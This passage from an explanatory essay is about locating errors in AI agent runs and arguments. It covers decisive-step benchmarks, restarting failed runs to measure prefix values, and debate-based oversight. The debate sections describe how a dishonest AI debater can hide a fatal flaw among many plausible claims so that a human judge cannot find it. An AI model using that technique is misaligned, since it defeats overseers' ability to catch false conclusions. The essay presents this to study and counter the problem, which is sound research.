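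With 14 reviewers in each group, the experiment is too small to settle the matter and could easily have missed a real difference in the number of defects found. The result on false alarms is based on seven comments, and di Biase and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes. A common correction for just the first three rows of the table would require $p$ to be below about 0.017. The difference in suggestions looks large, but a few reviewers who made many suggestions could have produced it.

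The experiment also compared only two sizes, and both were large. Each of the two submissions was a complete change with its own purpose, so the result provides little evidence about judging single lines or functions. Di Biase and colleagues cite an earlier study by Tao and Kim in which students did better on review tasks when the changes were separated, and took about as long. They also cite research that found reviewers more effective on small changes than on long, complex ones. Both findings favour small, complete changes, but the reviewers in these studies still judged coherent pieces of work.

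### A different size for each kind of error

A system doesn't have to use one size for everything. In 2023, Wu and colleagues trained a language model on fine-grained human feedback, using three reward models at once. The first looked for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text in parts of sentences. The second looked for factual errors one sentence at a time, and the third scored the whole answer for missing information. The total reward was a weighted sum:

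$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k \sum_{j} r_{k,j}$$

Here $r_{k,j}$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to its $j$-th unit, and $w_k$ is the weight of that kind of error. The third model has only one unit, the whole answer.

This design avoids having to find a single best size, but each additional check can reject good work, so a designer should add one only for errors that the existing checks miss. The table lists the smallest unit that reveals each kind of error, using examples from this and earlier sections. Some of these units are not continuous text.

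| Kind of error | Example | What the checker has to judge together |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The wrong year for the new speed limit | One atomic claim and a reliable source |
| Wrong calculation | A fall from 50 to 40 described as 25 percent | The result and the figures behind it |
| Unsupported inference | "So the new limit saved ten lives" | The conclusion and all its premises |
| Parts supported separately but not together | The limit cut in 2019 and the bus fares cut in 2022 | The full claim and the combined evidence |
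| Mismatch between parts of a program | One function returns kilometres and another expects miles | Both functions and the call that connects them |
| Contradiction | A kitchen that never uses nuts serves almond cake | Both statements, however far apart they are |
| Exceeded limit | Three affordable purchases that together cost €1,080 | All the purchases and the budget |
| Omission | A workshop plan that never invites anyone | The whole plan and its goal |
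| Misleading selection of facts | The new limit and the fall in deaths, with no mention of other causes | The whole text and what readers are likely to conclude from it |

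## Does an error belong to a single step?

Reporting the first wrong step makes sense only if the error belongs to a particular step. The earlier examples of missing invitations and contradictory replies are hard to assign to a single step. Records of AI agents allow a stricter test of whether an error has one location, because researchers can restart a failed run partway through and see whether the agent then succeeds.

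Most work on diagnosing agent failures assumes that a single step causes the failure. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a run may have hundreds of steps, "while only one early decision introduces the error" behind the failure.

### The earliest step that would have saved the run

Researchers usually call this step the decisive error. Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, take their definition from an earlier benchmark, Who&When. A step of a failed run is decisive if some replacement for it, with all the earlier steps unchanged, would have led to success. The step to report is the earliest one that qualifies:

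$$t_{\text{dec}} = \min\{t : \text{some replacement for step } t \text{ leads to success}\}$$

Taken literally, this picks the first step of almost any solvable task, because someone could replace the agent's first thought with the complete solution. So annotators also require that the original step was a mistake, which is a matter of judgement. The guidelines in *TrajAudit* count a step as a mistake only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction, not while it is weighing hypotheses.

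Even then, several steps can qualify. The workshop plan went €80 over budget, so spending €80 less on the room, the projector or lunch would have kept it within budget. Under the definition, the error is the room booking because the agent made it first, though the room's price may have been fair.

In other cases it is unclear whether any step is decisive. Suppose the agent overspends and later puts the wrong date on the invitations. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that everything after a corrected step goes right, which makes the overspending decisive. *CausalFlow* (2026) instead has the agent rerun the later steps. If the agent gets the date wrong every time, correcting either error alone doesn't save the run.

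Errors of omission are also hard to assign to a single step. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) repairs a run by finding the earliest step that the evidence contradicts and rewriting everything after it. On a set of general research questions, most failures occurred because the agent had never retrieved the relevant evidence, so those runs had no contradicted step where the repair could start.

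*DeFA* (2026) handles ties by having a language model decide which of the qualifying steps explains the failure most directly. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, consider the search for a single step "often ill-posed", because different corrections can each repair the same run. They re-examined 29 runs from Who&When and found the official label uncertain in 14. Nine of these contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistakes. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, one agent told another to click a button that didn't exist, and the second clicked an unrelated button instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the researchers saw no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

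The uncertain labels also affected the scores of models tested on them. GPT-5 matched the label in 53 percent of the clear cases and 7 percent of the uncertain ones. A low score on such a benchmark may therefore be due as much to the labels as to the model.

Wang and colleagues avoided some of this trouble in their own benchmark by keeping only runs that failed exactly one test, because a run that fails several may contain several separate mistakes. This reduced the collection from 364 runs to 102.

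### Restarting a failed run from different points

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, estimate the agent's chance of success from a given point in a failed run, instead of asking whether a correction would have saved the run. They restart the agent repeatedly from that point, without correcting anything, and count how often it succeeds. The chance of success after step $t$ is the prefix value $V(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the record of the run up to that step. StepWiser labels its chunks with a similar estimate, but in this paper each continuation has to fix real software within the agent's remaining steps.

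A failed run starts at the agent's usual success rate for the task and ends at 0. The loss at each step is the drop

$$\Delta_t = V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$$

and the drops add up to the success rate at the start. To measure whether the loss was sudden or gradual, Shen and colleagues divide the largest drop by the sum of all the drops:

$$C = \frac{\max_t \Delta_t^+}{\sum_t \Delta_t^+}$$

The plus sign means that a rise in $V$ counts as a drop of 0. They call a failure a cliff if this concentration, $C$, is at least 0.5, and erosion if it is lower. The step with the largest drop is their version of the decisive step.

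Two invented runs show the difference. The table gives $V$ at the start and after each step.

| Run | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | – |
| Erosion | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 |

The drops in the first run are 0, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.10. The third step accounts for 0.60 of the 0.75 lost, or 80 percent, so it makes sense to say the run failed there. In the second run, each of the five steps loses 0.15, or 20 percent of the total, so a reader could pick any of them as the step where the run went wrong.

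To measure real curves, the researchers ran an agent based on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of problems reported in real software projects. Before restarting a failed run, they rebuilt the software's state by repeating the recorded commands, and discarded the run if any result differed. This excluded about a quarter of runs. For the rest, they ran eight continuations from every fifth step (every tenth after step 50) and added more where $V$ fell sharply. The study covered 47 failed runs, with an average of 331 continuations each.

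Of these failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. In the typical run, the largest drop made up only 39 percent of the loss.

Even at a cliff, the agent may do nothing that looks wrong. In one run, it was fixing the spacing of figures in a plotting library. After step 5, it succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. At step 6, it searched for a different part of the code because it mistakenly thought the spacing had to be handled there. The search itself was harmless, but the agent succeeded in 0 of 32 continuations after it. Of the four models that judged this run, three identified step 17 as the error, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full, and the fourth identified step 49, where a test had passed.

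In a run on a mathematics library, by contrast, the agent's chances of success declined over about twenty steps while it pursued a wrong explanation of the bug. No single step accounted for more than a fifth of the decline.

### What the judges marked

The four judges were all OpenAI models. Each had to name the earliest mistake in a run or answer that there was none. The researchers also gave them ten successful runs to see whether they would find mistakes in good work.

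GPT-5.5 and o3 gave the same answer for 21 of the 57 runs, the most for any two judges from different model generations. But this figure includes runs in which both found no mistake. The paper's full list of labels shows that they picked the same step in only 8 of the 47 failed runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra agreed on 52 of the 57 runs, but they are closely related models, and each reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs.

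In 107 of 162 cases (66 percent), the agent's chance of success did not drop at the step a judge had marked. Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers on failed runs named the decisive step. A human annotator who labelled some of the runs did somewhat better, but the chance of success still did not drop at five of the ten labels tested.

Some of this mismatch comes from the measurements. The researchers usually ran 16 continuations from each side of a labelled step. If the true chance of success fell from 0.5 to 0.4, a test of that size would show no drop about a third of the time. The decisive steps they identified are also uncertain. In simulations based on the measured curves, their method found the exact step with the largest drop only 28 percent of the time and came within three steps of it 47 percent of the time. A perfect judge would therefore often appear to be wrong, though less often than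 these judges did.

A step can also be wrong without lowering $V$. If an agent misreads the same instruction in every run, its success rate at the start already reflects that mistake, so $V$ doesn't drop when it makes the mistake again. And a sensible search can lower $V$ if the results mislead the agent. The curve shows where this agent did worse than it usually does, while a judge looks for a step that was wrong given the evidence at the time. The judge can therefore be right to criticize a step even if $V$ doesn't drop there.

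The curve is the better guide, however, for deciding when to abandon a run. Shen and colleagues calculated the effect of restarting once a fresh start had a clearly better chance than continuing. On the affected tasks, this raised expected success from 44 to 57 percent, while restarting at a judge's label lowered it by 3 to 8 points. The calculation favours the curves because it assumes that a system using them would never restart a run that was going to succeed. But the advantage held when the researchers actually restarted the agent, which succeeded in 39 percent of 240 fresh attempts, compared with an estimated 26 percent if it had continued.

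#### Few tasks and one agent's view

Only 21 of the 150 tasks were suitable for the study. The agent always solved 77 tasks, never solved 28, and had nearly as consistent results on most of the others. If an agent almost always fails a task, $V$ starts near zero and no step can lower it much. The study therefore covers tasks of moderate difficulty for one agent, and the mix of cliffs and erosion might differ for other tasks or agents.

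$V$ also depends on the agent and on how many steps it has left. A better agent might recover from the wrong diagnosis in the plotting library, in which case the same record would have no cliff at step 6. In the main experiment, 31 percent of continuations ran out of steps. When the researchers restored the full number of steps in ten runs, the largest drop stayed within three steps of its original position in only six of them. A smaller agent produced a similar mix, with 20 cliffs and 40 cases of erosion, but it ran out of steps in 58 percent of continuations.

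Like other estimates from sampled completions, $V$ also needs a test of success, which an essay doesn't have.

### Early mistakes and repaired mistakes

The position of a mistake affects how easily a checker can find it. Wang and colleagues gave an AI investigator the record of each failed coding run, with most of the routine output hidden until the investigator requested it. When the labelled error was in the first fifth of the run, the investigator found the exact step in 19 to 26 percent of cases, depending on the model used. For errors between 35 and 65 percent of the way through, accuracy was 54 to 57 percent. When the investigator picked the wrong step, it was later than the labelled one 81 percent of the time.

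The researchers' explanation is that an early mistake has no earlier correct work to be compared with. If an agent works correctly for thirty steps and then misreads a result, the change is visible. But if it misunderstands the task at the start, every later step is consistent with the misunderstanding, and the first visible sign may be a failed test much later.

Wang and colleagues also tested 30 of their labels by correcting the marked step and letting the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded. This is consistent with the results of Shen and colleagues, because a corrected step can give the agent the right diagnosis, while a plain restart gives it no help. The test shows that the marked steps were good places to intervene. Wang and colleagues didn't compare them with corrections at other steps, which might have worked equally well, and they acknowledge that the test doesn't prove the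 marked step was the only cause.

Failed runs usually contain many mistakes. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, nearly eight per run. Each run had one critical error, which they define as the earliest decisive one. Of the other 331 errors, the agent later repaired 61.9 percent. Another 31.4 percent persisted to the end, an average of about two per run. The remaining 6.6 percent were never repaired but did no harm, as when an agent counted four search results as two and never used the number.

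Given these figures, the first-error convention would often select a mistake that the agent later fixed. Qi and colleagues instead follow each error through the rest of the run and classify it by whether the agent repaired it and whether it had a lasting effect.

| | Lasting effect | No lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | The error was fixed only after using up more than half the run | The agent noticed and fixed it in time |
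| Not repaired | The agent submitted the wrong order | The agent miscounted but never used the count |

Only errors with a lasting effect remain as candidates, and a language model picks the one that best explains the failure. This method had the highest average accuracy of those compared, but that was only 34 percent, and it scored 24 percent on coding runs of about 120 steps. People also found the coding runs harder. Chance-corrected agreement among three annotators was 0.67 on these runs, compared with 0.91 on shorter runs in which agents used tools and dealt with users.

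### Flaws that nobody can locate

An error can also belong to exactly one step that no one can identify. This problem comes up in AI debate, a proposed form of oversight in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. One debater breaks its argument into smaller claims, the other picks one to challenge, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle. The honest debater therefore has to know where the opponent's argument goes wrong.

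Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that trying to trace an error to a single step often fails. They had people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simplified version of one of their examples uses a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater says the number is prime. The honest debater can run a fast test that shows it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater then divides the possible factors, up to the square root of the number, into 1,000 ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. One of these claims is false, since the smaller prime must be in one of the ranges. To say which, the honest debater would have to factor the number,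 and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

The steps here have exact boundaries, and each makes one clear claim. Smaller steps don't help find the false claim, because dividing the ranges further only adds more true ones. Random checks don't help much either, since ten checks out of 1,000 would find it 1 percent of the time.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to defeat a judge, who could learn to distrust such arguments. They were more concerned about the physics debates, where they saw no reliable way to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An honest argument may also need dozens of claims, and the dishonest debater can always say that one of them is false without saying which. Every claim the judge checks in the honest argument is true, but so is almost every claim in the dishonest one.

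#### Premises that are probable one at a time

Ordinary arguments can have a milder form of this problem. If an argument needs $n$ premises, each with probability $p$, the probability that all of them are true can be anywhere in the range

$$\max\big(0,\ 1-n(1-p)\big)\ \le\ \Pr(\text{all true})\ \le\ p$$

The table shows three arguments with 20 premises, each of which is 95 percent probable.

| How the premises are related | Probability that all are true |
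|---|---|
| They are all true or all false together | 95 percent |
| They are independent | 36 percent |
| Exactly one is false, and it could equally be any of them | 0 |

A checker that accepts any premise whose probability is above 90 percent would accept all three arguments. In the second and third, the weakness comes from combining the premises, so the checker could judge each premise perfectly and still miss it.

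Barnes and Christiano show how to construct an argument of the third kind for any false conclusion $F$. The debater picks a statement $A$ that has a 50 percent chance of being true and claims both "$A$" and "if $A$, then $F$". Since $F$ is false, exactly one of these claims is false. The debater then defends each claim $X$ by picking another uncertain statement $B$ and claiming "if $B$, then $X$" and "if (if $B$, then $X$), then $X$". If $X$ is true, so are both new claims. If $X$ is false, exactly one of them is. After ten rounds of splitting, the argument has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ claims. Each has a 99.9 percent chance of being true, but one of them must be false.

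A checker can detect such a combination by judging each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Barnes and Christiano had their debaters estimate probabilities this way. By this method, the first premise of the third argument in the table has a probability of 95 percent, the nineteenth 50 percent and the last 0. But this method assigns the error to whichever premise comes last, just as a checker of the workshop budget assigns it to the agent's last purchase.

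The probability that all the premises so far are true falls by five percentage points with each premise, from 100 percent to 0. The concentration is 5 percent by the measure Shen and colleagues use for agent runs, so this counts as a very gradual failure even though only one premise is false.

### Debating without finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules of debate so that the honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, divides its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim to examine and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The prover is rewarded more the further off the probability is, but only if it gets the direction right. The two systems continue with smaller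 claims until a human judge settles the last one.

Suppose one of 20 claims is false and neither system can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 5 percent chance of being false. The prover has to pick one, and its pick is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.05. If the same thing happens in the next round, the estimator is off by $0.05^2$, or 0.0025. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw it can't locate. The estimator also gives a probability for every combination of true and false claims, so it can assign 95 percent probability to each claim but no probability to all 20 being true.

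The main theorem shows that, averaged over many questions, an estimator can keep a dishonest prover from gaining much by using not too much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can count on winning only under two further assumptions. It must know the right answer to every claim that might come up, and its argument must be stable. An argument is stable if small chances of error in the claims cause only a small chance of error in the conclusion. If each claim has a chance of at most $\epsilon$ of being changed, then

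$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

for some small number $\rho$.

For example, suppose people accept that lower speed limits save lives if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 studies support it, 17 of them would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, and $\rho$ is about 4. If only 50 do, one wrong study is enough, and $\rho$ is 50. An argument that needs all of its 20 premises has a $\rho$ of 20.

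The guarantee also holds only on average, so the method can still get individual questions wrong. The theorem's limit on the estimator's computing power contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims in each round. For 20 claims that is about $10^{18}$, so the researchers assume that $q$ is small. The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one uses the correct answers, so in practice the estimator would have to learn its strategy through training. An earlier version of the main theorem contained an error, which the researchers fixed by changing the definition of stability.

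Some of the same researchers have since removed two of these limits. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the challenger can either object that the argument depends too heavily on individual claims, which wins the debate if it is true, or pick one claim to examine. If someone falsely says that 66 of the 99 studies support the conclusion, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be wrong, so a random pick finds a wrong one about a quarter of the time. If similar arguments support each claim for two more levels, the chance of following the error through all three levels is about 1 in 64. About 290 repeated debates would then find an error 99 percent of the time, whereas three full levels with 99 claims in every argument contain 970,299 claims at the bottom.

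This guarantee holds for every question rather than only on average, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking the judge questions. However, both protocols reject unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that theirs has to, because it can't separate correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones.

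Mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense because one false step can ruin the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean for mathematical claims and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. A plan in which every part has to work fits neither category well. Like a proof, it depends on each of its parts, but Lean can't confirm that a room will be free or that the guests will come. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions had no justification short enough or robust enough to check by looking for flaws.
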